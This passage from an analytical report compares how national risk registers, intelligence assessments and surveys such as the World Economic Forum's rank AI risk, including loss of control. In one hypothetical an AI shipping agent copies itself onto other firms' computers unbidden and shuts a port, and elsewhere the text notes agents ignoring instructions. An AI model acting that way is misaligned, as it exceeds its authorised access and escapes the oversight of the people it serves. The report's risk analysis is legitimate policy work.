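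The Prime Minister's Office also said the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Much of that money is for defence against people who attack with AI, a danger the register already covers in its cyber entries. The government's next planned document, a National Cyber Action Plan due on 9 December, is also about cyber defence. The 30 November announcement contains no plan to change the register.

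### The gap between policy and the register

By early December 2026, policy on loss of control of AI was well ahead of the public register. The risk had received some of what a listed risk normally gets, but through means other than listing.

| What a risk in the classified assessment normally has | What loss of control had by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A lead department | Several bodies working on it, including the Cabinet Office and the AI Security Institute |
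| A scenario | Scenarios in an unpublished DSIT register |
| Scores for likelihood and impact | None published |
| A response plan | Early work on responding to agent incidents, and money for a response capability |

Timing explains some of the gap, because the July edition came out before the government set out its response to the summer's incidents. Funding and new laws may also do more for safety than an entry in the register. But officials can now revise a single risk whenever the evidence changes, so timing becomes a weaker excuse each month.

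Treating AI only as a chronic risk is also getting harder to defend. The Cabinet Office, which produces the register, said in October that it was preparing for "serious incidents" involving autonomous agents. Such an incident would fit the government's own definition of an acute risk. Officials could keep AI's gradual effects on jobs and public trust in the chronic category and give a sudden loss of control its own entry, much as they already treat climate change as a chronic risk and list heatwaves separately.

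It is still hard to write a loss-of-control scenario and estimate its likelihood, which is a fair reason for caution, though the government has more to work with than it did in February. Officials may have added loss of control to the classified assessment since then. That would help departments and local resilience forums, but businesses and voluntary groups can see only the public register, so they would still have no scenario to plan for.

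## AI in the risk and threat assessments of other governments

The Dutch risk register works much like the British one, and it also leaves AI off its scored list of emergencies, which has more than sixty scenarios. American intelligence agencies give AI a section in their yearly threat report, but most of it is about China's attempt to overtake the US. Canadian officials have written several scenarios about AI's future, which they offer as aids to thinking and not as predictions.

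The differences are partly due to the type of document. A hazard register like the UK's is organised around events, whoever or whatever causes them. Threat assessments focus on adversaries, covering who wants to do harm, what they can do, and how their intentions and capabilities are changing. Foresight reports can describe possible futures without estimating how likely they are.

### The Dutch register

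The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of seven organisations that includes the national public health institute and both Dutch intelligence services, produced the Netherlands' national risk analysis, the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). In January and February 2022, experts scored each scenario on five-point scales for likelihood and impact. The impact score combines harm to six national interests, which range from physical safety to the international legal order. As in the UK, the analysis shows attacks and accidents on the same diagram.

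Only two scenarios reached the top impact level, "catastrophic". One was a flood from the sea, which the experts thought unlikely. The other was a pandemic slightly worse than Covid, which they thought somewhat likely. The analysts declined to name a single greatest risk but picked out nine scenarios that scored high on both likelihood and impact. Five involve weather, wildfire or disease, two involve trade and energy imports, and two are an attack on a cloud computing provider and a Russian campaign to inflame public debate.

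In the chapter on cyber threats, the analysts call advanced AI-based attacks a "dormant threat" (*sluimerende dreiging*) and give them no score. AI also plays a small part in one of the nine high-scoring scenarios, a Russian campaign in which the attackers use deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images made with AI), among other tools, to stir up arguments about refugees and Covid. The analysts score the campaign as a whole, so a reader can't tell how much the deepfakes add to the score. AI's contribution to the scores of the British cyber entries can't be separated out either.

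The category of dormant threats serves much the same purpose as the UK's category of chronic risks. The Dutch analysts give the example of valuable knowledge being slowly lost to foreign buyers. The probability and impact of this loss are hard to estimate because its effects are uncertain and unfold over a long time. Climate change is also slow, but the analysts treated it as a driver that makes several scored scenarios worse. They gave separate discussions to climate change and three other cross-cutting subjects, none of which was AI.

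The experts did their scoring months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is understandable that the analysis has no AI scenario. The Netherlands still relies on this analysis, though, which is harder to explain. In its international security strategy for 2026 to 2030, the Dutch government (2026) confirmed that the 2022 analysis, and the national strategy based on it, remain the framework for the whole government.

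The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid published an update, *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024). Its analysts reviewed what had changed in each threat theme, then surveyed new technologies, listing AI first. AI also appears within the themes. On infectious disease, for example, the analysts wrote that AI could speed up the genetic analysis of dangerous microbes, but that technical progress might also make it easier for people with bad intentions to get information about harmful agents. Such people would still need money, equipment and materials. The analysts concluded that the overall threat from infectious disease had not changed significantly.

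AI had become a heading but was still not a threat theme. The Dutch government's summary of the network's findings for parliament listed four areas in transition: technology, geopolitics, climate and the economy.

### The Dutch intelligence services

In their 2024 report on AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, the Dutch general and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) expected AI to strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. In their view, the danger lies in how people use the technology and what they intend, not in the technology itself. One person might use ChatGPT to summarise a long report, while another uses it to write fraudulent emails.

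This assessment treats AI purely as a threat multiplier. The services also wrote that AI would "certainly not" mean the end of humanity, in a passage warning against both extremes, including the idea that AI will solve every problem. "Certainly" is a surprising word from intelligence analysts, who say "probably" about most things, including the claim that AI strengthens existing threats. Their main support seems to be a remark that most experts doubted whether AI with the full range of human abilities would ever exist.

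Elsewhere in their analysis, the services call it a large and possibly dangerous shortcoming that nobody can follow how modern language models reach their outputs. This fits badly with their focus on intentions, because a system that nobody understands can do damage without anyone intending it. The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 were small examples, and an analyst who looked only at the user's intentions would find nothing hostile in them.

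By November 2026 the Dutch warnings were much more urgent. NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026), the yearly assessment of cyber threats, has a subtitle that translates as "AI speeds up, deepens and broadens the threat". NCTV reports that hostile states and criminals are improving faster than Dutch organisations can protect themselves. It considers a cyber incident that disrupts society a matter of when, not if. (In 2022 the analysts' network had used that phrase about wildfires.)

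AI had gone from a dormant threat to the headline in four years, but NCTV still organised its assessment around the people behind the attacks. It describes Russian hackers who tried to get into Signal and WhatsApp accounts, and others who used internet-connected cameras to follow military deliveries to Ukraine. It expects AI to make such attackers more dangerous. The police, the public prosecutor and five other Dutch bodies took the same view in a joint statement, NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*. They expected cyberattacks to become more frequent, larger and more complex.

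### The American threat assessment

Congress requires the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) to publish an Annual Threat Assessment. The March 2026 edition mainly covers the most direct and serious threats to the US over the following year. The agencies do not score the threats. They cover threats to the homeland first, then the rest by type and region. Their top concerns for the homeland are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

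Those top concerns include weapons of mass destruction but not AI. AI opens the next chapter, "Technological Challenges", ahead of quantum computing, and the chapters on military, space, cyber and weapons threats come later. This order doesn't mean that American intelligence ranks AI above nuclear weapons, though the headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) slightly suggests it. Defense One more accurately calls AI a "major subtheme". It also points out that the agencies leave out disinformation, one of the first AI harms that British officials named in 2023.

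Most of the AI section is about which country leads in AI. The agencies describe China as the most capable competitor and expect it to try to displace the US as the global leader by 2030. They also discuss the supply of advanced chips and the use of AI to influence targeting in recent wars. In two sentences on control, they call it essential that humans keep control of the machines and of how people use AI, and they call for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before military and intelligence applications come into wide use. They don't describe what might go wrong or say how likely it is.

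The short time horizon does not fully explain this, because in the same document the agencies project that the number of missiles able to threaten the US will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They are willing to look nine years ahead when a foreign military has a programme they can observe and count.

The American assessment has no chapter on pandemics or extreme weather, though it mentions extreme weather as a cause of migration. A pandemic has the highest possible impact score in both the British and the Dutch registers. A virus has no intentions, so it fits poorly into the work of analysts whose stated job includes warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". The lack of a chapter therefore does not show that American officials think a pandemic is harmless.

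The agencies do make at least one exception, warning in the chapter on weapons that advances in biotechnology could lead to the accidental release of a pathogen. They list gene editing and synthetic biology among the technologies involved, but not AI, which British officials have linked to the design of bioweapons. A threat assessment can therefore include an accident, at least if the accident comes from the same kind of work as a weapon.

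The assessment also reflects political priorities. Its foreword cites President Trump's National Security Strategy, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, cited it again when she presented the report to the Senate, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 2026 threat assessment* (2026). These priorities probably help explain the prominence of migration, and may also help explain the emphasis on winning the AI race. A separate assessment by the research organisation RAND, required by a different law, gives a broader American view of catastrophe.

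### Canadian foresight and a shared cyber warning

Canada scores emergencies in its National Risk Profile. A different part of the federal government, Policy Horizons Canada, studies possible futures for policy makers and has written about AI's long-term future. Its *Foresight on AI* (2026) uses four scenarios to explore AI's possible future capabilities and its longer-term risks and opportunities. It presents the scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions. An earlier report from the organisation offered ten insights into how AI might develop and warned that the technology could move faster than decision makers can.

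Foresight scenarios suit a danger without precedent because writing them requires neither a past case nor a probability. But a minister can't use them to decide whether AI deserves more money than floods. A foresight report can make a danger easier to imagine and may well improve a later risk assessment, but it doesn't replace that assessment.

Canada has taken a much more definite position on cyber attacks, together with its allies. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of the cyber security agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI increases the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats, and also expected it to improve defences over time. Five governments publicly share the view that AI is a threat multiplier, at least for cyber attacks, but one joint statement is weaker evidence than five separate assessments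 would be.

### A danger with no adversary and no precedent

A hypothetical case shows how much a document's form matters. Suppose a shipping company uses an AI agent to schedule deliveries. The agent starts copying itself onto other companies' computers without being told to, and the port of Rotterdam has to close for a week. Nothing like this has ever happened before.

Intelligence analysts would first look for someone behind the event. If they found Russian hackers, they would report it under Russia and could then study what Russia might do next. If they found nobody, they could describe capabilities but no intent. They could try treating the agent itself as the adversary, but not under the Dutch services' approach, which places the danger in the user's intentions. The agent might well come from an American company, since the American agencies say that the US leads in AI, and intelligence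 services don't normally watch friendly companies as potential enemies. Before the event, a danger like this would probably get a general sentence about keeping humans in control.

A hazard register is much better suited to threats without an adversary, since it already covers events such as floods. Officials could score a port closure by its effect on trade and supplies, whatever the cause.

The lack of precedent is more of a problem, but it doesn't always stop experts from assessing a risk. The Dutch experts scored the breakup of NATO, which they rated somewhat likely and "very serious", as well as an Islamic State takeover of Morocco and the use of nuclear weapons between Saudi Arabia and Iran. None of these had ever happened, but the experts could judge them because somebody had written a specific scenario for each, with actors and motives that political analysts know well.

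AI lacks an agreed story of this kind. *Baseline and trajectory of AI*, from Clingendael, an international relations institute and one of the seven organisations behind the Dutch register, reports after conversations with experts that uncertainty about the pace of AI makes prediction impossible and scenario planning very difficult. Despite this difficulty, the Dutch could write a scenario for one specific failure of an AI agent without predicting the whole future of the technology. They wrote one for the breakup of NATO, which has no timetable either.

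A danger stays among the dormant threats if nobody writes a scenario for it. The Dutch analysts say their scenarios are illustrations and don't cover everything. But they also intend the diagram to help the government set priorities, and ministers can easily overlook a danger that isn't on it.

Filing the Rotterdam case under an existing heading would cause another problem. The Dutch experts rated the impact of most cyber scenarios as fairly modest, partly because providers have a commercial interest in repairing their systems quickly, so disruptions tend to be short. An agent that keeps spreading while engineers try to remove it would undermine that reasoning.

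### The treatments compared

| Country | Document | Starts from | How AI appears | Score or rank for AI | Hazards placed above AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | National Risk Register, 2026 | Events | A chronic risk that makes scored risks worse | None | No direct ranking; pandemic and loss of drinking water have the top impact score |
| Netherlands | National risk analysis, 2022 | Events | A dormant threat under cyber; deepfakes in one scored scenario | None | No direct ranking; sea flood and pandemic have the top impact score |
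| Netherlands | Intelligence services' analysis of AI, 2024 | National interests and the actors who threaten them | A multiplier of nearly all existing threats | None | No comparison |
| US | Annual Threat Assessment, 2026 | Adversaries, types of threat and regions | Its own section, mostly about competition with China | None | AI is absent from the top concerns, which include drugs, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction |
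| Canada | *Foresight on AI*, 2026 | Possible futures | The subject of four scenarios | None | No comparison |

On this evidence, the UK's treatment of AI risk looks normal, and in some ways fuller than the other governments'. The UK has published a chapter on AI as a risk in its own right, and one of its departments has written loss-of-control scenarios.

Four countries are a small sample, and these four are wealthy NATO members that work closely together. Their officials may see AI as a threat multiplier partly because they read one another's assessments. Their documents don't show how China or India assesses AI, or how a country that buys all its AI from abroad would assess it. The documents were also published at different times, and the only foreign register in the table is more than four years old.

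Secrecy limits the comparison further. The American agencies offer policy makers more information in classified briefings, and the Dutch and Canadian governments may also have assessments that they don't publish. Any of the three could have unpublished loss-of-control scenarios, as the UK does.

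## The World Economic Forum's survey of global risks

Unlike these four governments, the World Economic Forum ranks AI. Its latest report places AI 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten. All three rankings come from the Global Risks Perception Survey, in which nobody estimates a probability.

### Who answers, and what they answer

According to the appendices of the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the Forum received 1,564 survey responses and kept 1,302. It removed repeat submissions, responses that took less than two minutes, and responses that answered no questions beyond those about the respondent's own background.

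Two minutes is a low threshold, because someone who rated all 33 risks over both periods would give 66 ratings, and the questionnaire also asks about consequences, remedies and the general outlook. Most people probably took much longer, but their answers are still quick judgements on a very wide range of subjects.

Of the respondents, 38% came from business, 24% from academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from government and international organisations. About 60% were men, and 11% were under 30. More than half lived in Europe or Northern America, and 7% lived in Southern Asia, which has about a quarter of the world's population. The Forum gives every response the same weight, so business has about four times as much influence on the result as government.

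The Forum calls its respondents leaders and experts, but few of them can be experts on AI. In the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020), which breaks respondents down by field, 13% gave technology as their expertise and 25% gave economics. Respondents rate risks outside their own fields, and all ratings count equally, so a public debt specialist's rating of AI counts as much as an AI specialist's. The survey is therefore a reasonable guide to what influential people worry about, but much weaker evidence about the dangers themselves.

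Another problem is that the severity question is ambiguous. The Forum asks people to rate each risk's "likely impact" from 1 to 7. Some may rate how bad the event would be, while others may give it a lower score because they think it is improbable, as in the example of the laboratory-made virus.

### AI's three places

Each respondent chose a single risk for 2026. AI's 8th place rests on only about 50 votes, or 4% of the 1,302 respondents. Cyber insecurity came 9th with 3%, about a dozen fewer votes on the rounded figures. Both were new to the top ten. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of sanctions, tariffs and similar tools against rivals, came first with 18%.

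The average scores behind the other two rankings are more informative than the rankings themselves. The World Economic Forum reports an average severity for AI of 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. The middle of the scale is 4, so respondents rated AI's short-term severity only slightly below the middle, even though it ranked 30th of 33 risks.

Ranks can make small differences in ratings look large. In the ten-year ranking, geoeconomic confrontation came 19th with an average rating of 4.57, which is 14 places but only 0.71 points below AI, or about 0.05 points per place. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 1.5 points. With 1,105 respondents, the standard error of an average would be about 1.5/√1,105, or 0.045 points, which is nearly the average gap between neighbouring places. A move of one place therefore means very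 little, but a gap of 14 places is far too large to be chance.

The table compares AI with some of the other risks. The first column of figures shows each risk's share of the choices for 2026.

| Risk | Choices for 2026 | Place over two years | Place over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 8% | 4th | 1st |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 1% | 26th | 2nd |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 2% | 24th | 3rd |
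| Misinformation and disinformation | 7% | 2nd | 4th |
| AI | 4% | 30th | 5th |
| Cyber insecurity | 3% | 6th | 8th |
| Armed conflict involving states | 14% | 5th | 12th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28th | 20th |
| Infectious diseases | 1% | 27th | 22nd |

The World Economic Forum said in its press release that AI shows the "starkest trajectory" of any risk, because it climbs 25 places between the two lists. But two environmental risks climb nearly as far. Biodiversity loss climbs 24 places, and critical change to Earth systems (such as collapsing ice sheets) climbs 21. The World Economic Forum acknowledges in the report itself that biodiversity loss worsens more than AI when measured by average score.

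The low rankings for weapons and disease are harder to take at face value. Over a two-year horizon, respondents ranked pollution 9th and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 28th. They are unlikely to think a nuclear war would do less damage than pollution, so many of them probably lowered the rating because they thought such a war improbable. (Respondents under 30 were more worried, and ranked these weapons 10th over ten years.) If respondents discounted nuclear war in this way, they may well have discounted an AI catastrophe too. AI's 30th place would then be compatible with a belief that AI could do enormous harm by 2028 but probably won't.

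The scale also stops at 7, so someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can score it no higher than another respondent might score worsening floods. And a small group with extreme views hardly changes the average. If 95 people out of 100 give AI a 5 and the other five give it a 7, the average is 5.1.

Respondents were relatively relaxed about technology in general. The Forum asked them to rate the outlook in each of five areas on a scale from "calm" to "stormy". For technology, 32% chose one of the two mildest options for the next two years and 18% for the next ten. Nearly three-quarters expected a turbulent or stormy decade for the environment.

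### What counts as an AI risk

The Forum defines adverse outcomes of AI as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities". The definition covers consequences for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, and it explicitly includes generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. Because both a wave of layoffs and human extinction would qualify, two people who give AI the same score could have very different events in mind.

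The definition is broad and overlaps with other entries on the list. The World Economic Forum has separate entries for cyber insecurity, which includes online fraud; misinformation and disinformation, which covers manipulated and fabricated content; and lack of economic opportunity, which includes jobs lost to automation. Surveillance, online harms and crime also have their own entries.

If criminals used AI to imitate a company director's voice and persuade an employee to send them the firm's savings, one respondent might classify this as an AI risk, another as cyber insecurity and a third as crime. The Forum gives no rule for classifying such cases, so respondents have to decide for themselves.

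The overlap matters most for the two-year ranking, because the overlapping entries include several AI harms that people already experience. Misinformation ranked 2nd and cyber insecurity 6th. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may have rated AI low because they see its dangers as distant, or because they see them as part of more current risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. Adding the entries together wouldn't correct for the overlap, since most cyberattacks and false stories would exist in some form without AI.

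Another part of the survey gives some idea of what respondents had in mind. The Forum showed each of them ten randomly chosen risks and asked them to pick up to five other risks that each would trigger. The resulting map for AI links it to 13 other risks, including misinformation, cyber insecurity, unemployment, inequality and surveillance. Armed conflict, infectious diseases, and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are not among them.

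The Forum leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents identified, so some respondents may have connected AI with weapons or war, but most apparently did not. British officials have linked AI to biological weapons, but the Forum's respondents seem to have had milder harms in mind when they ranked AI 5th.

### The Forum's chapter on AI

The report also has a chapter called "AI at large", which the Forum's staff wrote with help from outside specialists. It covers worst cases without indicating how probable they are. For the report as a whole, the Forum consulted 161 people in interviews and workshops between May and November 2025.

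The World Economic Forum gives the most space to jobs. It cites one estimate that AI and other changes will create 170 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and displace 92 million, for a net gain of 78 million. It also cites a much bleaker view, in which AI eliminates up to half of entry-level office jobs in the US within five years and pushes unemployment to 10–20%. In the Forum's bad scenario, productivity and unemployment rise together. The owners of AI systems and the most skilled workers get richer while the middle class shrinks. Spending falls, and governments already deep in debt can't afford to help. Unemployed graduates and managers, who are used to being heard, become an angry political force.

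The writers then ask what people would do without work. A government might pay everyone a basic income, but money would not replace the sense of purpose that many people get from a job. Unemployed people have somewhat higher rates of depression and anxiety, even in countries with generous welfare, and finding work again reduces them. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from societies where most people have jobs, and unemployment might feel quite different if nearly everyone shared it. The writers also worry that people who let AI think for them will lose skills, and that AI companions will make people lonelier.

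The Forum expects realistic fakes to become so common within a decade that citizens may be unable to tell truth from deception. A politician could dismiss a genuine recording of a scandal as a fake, and voters would have no good way to check. The Forum also counts this harm under misinformation in its survey, which is another example of how hard the categories are to separate.

The Global Risks Report then calls a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies". It mostly describes a gradual process in which AI agents and robots take over one function after another in the economy, culture and government, and people slowly lose influence over all three. According to the report, this could happen over the next decade even if AI improves only step by step. The report also describes a faster route, in which companies use AI agents to develop better AI agents until the companies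 no longer understand how their own systems work.

Gradual loss of control differs from the emergency that British ministers discussed in October 2026 because no AI agent has to escape or disobey. Each decision to hand over a task could look sensible at the time, and there might be no single day on which people lost control. In the UK's terms it would be a chronic risk, and a scenario with a date and a casualty estimate would describe it badly.

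The passage on loss of control is only two paragraphs long and sits under a heading about loss of purpose. The risk is not among the three points at the top of the chapter, which are an economy split between winners and losers, the loss of purpose and shared facts, and military escalation. The phrase "ultimate threat" comes from the report's text, not from survey responses. The survey had no separate entry for loss of control, so nobody knows how respondents would have rated it.

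The military section gives a more concrete example, in which an automated warning system mistakes a missile test for an attack and an adversary's AI system reacts to the resulting defensive moves before any leader can step in. A crisis that once took hours or days to escalate could now take seconds. The Forum considers this especially dangerous because some countries have begun to use AI in parts of their nuclear command systems. Keeping a human in charge would help, but people under pressure may trust the machine too much, and an enemy could feed them fabricated orders or battlefield footage. The Forum also warns that small groups might use AI to design biological weapons.

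The chapter includes war, bioweapons and loss of control, while the respondents' map of AI's effects is mostly about work, information and cyber security. Quoting AI's 5th place as evidence of concern about human extinction therefore combines the respondents' ranking with fears that come from the chapter.

### What business leaders said about their own countries

The Forum also runs the Executive Opinion Survey, which covers national risks. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies chose the five risks most likely to pose the biggest threat to their country in the next two years. They chose from a list of 34 risks, similar to the list in the global survey.

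AI came first in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam. It came second in Ghana and Saudi Arabia and fourth in the US, behind an economic downturn, declining health and misinformation. In all, it reached the top five in 20 economies, but not in the UK, where executives were more worried about a downturn, public services, misinformation, labour shortages and unemployment. Mainland China is not among the 116 economies.

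The difference in method explains at least part of the gap between this result and AI's 30th place over the same two years. Each executive, whether very or slightly worried about AI, has to decide whether it belongs in their top five, and a worried minority can push it up the national list. In the global survey, everyone who rates AI affects its average, including people who think it harmless. The executives were also thinking about their own countries, where jobs and competitiveness may weigh more heavily than in a question about the whole world.

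The national results are also likely to be noisy. On average, about 95 executives answered in each economy, and some samples must have been smaller. Most of Germany's nine neighbours have similar economies and trade closely with it, yet AI made the top five in only one of them, Belgium, where it ranked 5th. German executives may have had a special reason for concern, but a difference this sharp could also come from who happened to answer. The result is better evidence that many business leaders already took AI seriously in early 2025 than that Germany faced an unusual danger.

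### AI in earlier editions

AI began to rise in the ten-year ranking before the Forum gave it a separate entry. In 2020 the Forum grouped it with geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and synthetic biology under "adverse consequences of technological advances". *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), the Forum's review of recent editions, lists a similar combined entry in 8th place for 2022.

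| Edition | Entry that covers AI | Place over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Adverse technological advances | Outside the top ten for both likelihood and impact |
| 2022 | Adverse tech advances | 8th |
| 2025 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 6th |
| 2026 | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 5th |

The direction of the change is clear, but its size is not, because the entry, the scoring and the respondents all changed between surveys. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) drew on just over 900 leaders, several hundred fewer than the next year's report. The Forum warned in 2020 that risks may not be strictly comparable across years because the definitions and the list of risks evolve. The rise from 6th to 5th could easily be noise.

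The change in scoring matters most for comparisons with risk registers. In the 2020 edition, 718 respondents scored each risk from 1 to 5 on its likelihood of occurring within ten years and, separately, on its impact if it did. The World Economic Forum averaged the two sets of scores and plotted them against each other, much as British and Dutch officials do. It has since dropped likelihood from the long-term questions, which now cover only severity.

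Weapons of mass destruction illustrate how this change affected the rankings. In 2020 they ranked 2nd by impact but missed the top ten by likelihood, which showed that respondents considered them terrible but fairly unlikely. In 2026 the nearest equivalent entry ranked a middling 20th for severity over ten years, with no separate rank for likelihood. Part of the drop may reflect a real change of opinion or the slightly different definition, but respondents may also be factoring likelihood into their severity ratings now that the survey doesn't ask about it separately.

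The older method would have been more useful for AI, because scores for likelihood and harm differ most when people consider a danger very harmful but uncertain. If the Forum had asked for both in 2025, the survey would show whether respondents ranked AI 30th over two years because they thought a disaster unlikely or because they expected one to do little harm.

### Infectious disease in the January 2020 edition

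The Forum published its 2020 report that January, just before Covid became a pandemic, so the report is a natural test of how well the survey identifies a coming disaster. Respondents, who answered in September and October 2019, ranked infectious diseases 10th by impact over the next decade and outside the top ten by likelihood.

The short-term questions did worse. The Forum gave respondents a list of 40 issues and asked whether the risk from each would rise or fall in 2020. The list didn't include epidemics, and the closest item was the effects of pollution on health. Respondents most often expected rising risks from economic confrontations between major powers (78.5%) and political polarisation within countries (78.4%), while 72.8% expected a growing risk of recession in a major economy. Recessions did follow, mainly because of COVID-19.

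It would be unfair to blame the respondents for failing to predict Covid, which nobody had identified when they answered. Severe pandemics are also rare, so a modest score for likelihood over ten years may have been sensible, and a single event can't show whether it was too low. It is fairer to criticize the Forum for the missing item, because respondents could not rate a danger it had not listed, though they could write in an issue of their own.

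The same report's chapter on health was a better guide to 2020 than its rankings were. In it, the World Economic Forum warned that health systems were under-prepared for significant outbreaks of emerging diseases. It cited an assessment of 195 countries that found none fully ready for an epidemic or pandemic, and said that society's vulnerability to the economic effects of such a crisis appeared to be growing.

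The rankings changed quickly once the pandemic had begun. In the next survey, of more than 650 people, infectious diseases and "livelihood crises" led the list of threats for the next two years, according to Reuters' *Epidemics lead world's biggest short-term risks* (2021). Five years later, infectious diseases had fallen to 27th on the two-year list. The UK's register, by contrast, still gives a pandemic its top impact score.

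Pandemics or infectious diseases made the Forum's top five risks by impact in three editions between 2007 and 2019, but dropped out each time. In *15 years of risk*, Granados Franco (2020), the lead author of the 2020 report, wrote that concern in the survey had moved from the economy to the climate as people gained knowledge and experience of climate change, and warned that short-term thinking could create blind spots. Learning from experience is reasonable for dangers that build up or recur, but it works badly for a danger that gives little warning the first time.

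Saadia Zahidi, the Forum's managing director, wrote in the preface to the 2026 edition that the report "does not offer predictions" and instead presents a range of possible futures. In the press release, Zahidi called it "an early warning system". The two descriptions are compatible, since a warning can be useful without a probability. But people who rely on an early warning system can reasonably criticize it for missing a pandemic, and that criticism wouldn't apply to a report that makes no predictions.

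Respondents to the latest survey answered almost a year before the AI agent incidents of summer 2026, so their ratings don't show how those incidents changed opinion. If people react to the incidents even partly as they reacted to Covid, AI will rise well above 30th in the next survey's two-year ranking. Such a rise would be weak evidence that the danger had grown by the same amount.

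## Surveys of businesses, international officials and the public

On 14 January 2026, the World Economic Forum published the ranking that put AI 30th over a two-year horizon, and the German insurer Allianz (2026) published one that put AI 2nd. The two results are compatible because the Forum asked about harm to the world, while Allianz asked what worries companies.

### AI as a business risk

The annual Allianz Risk Barometer ranks the most important corporate concerns for the year ahead. The 2026 edition surveyed 3,338 risk management experts in 97 countries and territories. Cyber incidents came first for the fifth year in a row, with 42% of responses, and AI came second with 32%. Respondents could choose up to three risks, so the percentages measure how many people share a concern, not how much damage they expect.

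AI had ranked 10th a year earlier and was still 12th in the 2024 edition, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. Allianz links the jump to adoption, because companies that build AI into their core operations have more to lose when it goes wrong. If that is the main reason, AI could rise in this ranking without becoming more dangerous to the world.

The rise is too broad to be a sampling fluke. AI came 2nd in the Americas, in Asia Pacific, and in Africa and the Middle East, and 3rd in Europe. It was in the top three for large, mid-sized and small firms. Results for single countries look much less reliable. Allianz lists AI as the top risk in Australia, Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Greece, Hungary and Mexico. Less than a year earlier, business leaders in the Forum's survey of national risks had put AI first in three countries, none of which is among these seven.

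### What companies have in mind

Allianz's entry for AI lists implementation challenges, liability exposures, and misinformation or disinformation as examples of the risk. Respondents were mainly concerned about operational, legal and reputational problems, including errors that spread through automated workflows, penalties under new regulations, and brand damage from biased decisions.

Some of these risks are serious for a company but not for humanity, and don't involve AI doing any harm. Allianz warns that a company stuck in pilot projects may keep spending without getting much value back. Such a company could lose customers to a rival that uses AI better.

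If a bank used an AI system to decide who gets a loan, and the system rejected qualified applicants from one ethnic group, the regulator might fine the bank £5 million and newspapers might cover the story for a week. The bank would have trouble in all three of the areas that Allianz describes. But a loss of that size would get the lowest score for economic cost in the UK's National Risk Register, and the case would have caused no deaths.

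The one-year horizon also keeps catastrophe out of the ranking. A risk manager might agree with Toby Ord that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. If the risk is the same every year, the chance for the coming year is 1 − 0.9⁰·⁰¹, or about 0.1%. A lawsuit over a faulty chatbot is much more likely, and the company can do something about it. The manager could sensibly vote for AI because of the lawsuit, or leave it out, and neither vote would show whether they accept Ord's estimate.

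Some of the operational worries resemble those of safety researchers. Allianz includes "failed or misaligned systems" among them, and companies are preparing in case they have to withdraw a malfunctioning model quickly. An AI agent that ignores its instructions would be both an operational risk to the company running it and a small example of lost control. But the ranking doesn't distinguish respondents who had such an agent in mind from those who were thinking about copyright.

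Although AI ranked 2nd among the risks, 44% of the 1,084 respondents who answered a question about its benefits and risks said it was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and 19% said the opposite.

AI ranks much higher in the survey than it would by business losses so far. Allianz's *AI Risk* reports that the number of clearly confirmed AI-related losses is still limited. On current insurance claims alone, AI would not be among the most significant causes of loss. But the 32% measures what respondents expect in the year ahead, and claims are made only after damage occurs, so current claims don't show that the respondents are wrong.

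Other business surveys have put AI lower. According to Insurance Business' *Global risk perceptions surge as public sees growing fragmentation*, a survey by the insurance broker Aon ranked AI outside the top ten risks but projected that it would enter within three years.

### Insurers on risks to society

The French insurer AXA asks experts about risks to society over the next five to ten years, as well as risks to their own firms (Claims Journal, 2024). According to AXA UK's *The AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (2025), 3,595 insurance experts and 23,000 members of the public took part in the 2025 edition.

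The experts ranked "AI and big data" fourth, behind climate change, geopolitical instability and cybersecurity. Atlas Magazine's *AXA releases 12th edition Future Risks Report* lists the same top four in the same order for 2024.

In autumn 2024, insurance experts ranked AI 4th as a risk to society. A few months later, Allianz's respondents ranked it 10th as a risk to companies. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that specialists already expected AI to cause trouble for society over the next decade, while many of them did not yet expect it to cause trouble for their employers within a year.

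### The United Nations survey

The United Nations has published two editions of its Global Risk Report, the latest in September 2026. For that edition, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries. They work in government, business, civil society and the UN system, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). For each of 28 risks, they judged how likely it was, how severe, how soon it might happen, and how ready multilateral institutions were to handle it. (Multilateral institutions are bodies through which many countries act together, such as the UN itself.)

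Concern about AI and "frontier technologies" rose sharply from the first edition. The UN counts the fear that technology will concentrate power in a few hands as part of this concern. Inaction on climate change remained the most important risk. The UN doesn't give a rank for AI's importance in its key findings, but it does report that biorisks and new pandemics fell more than any other risk.

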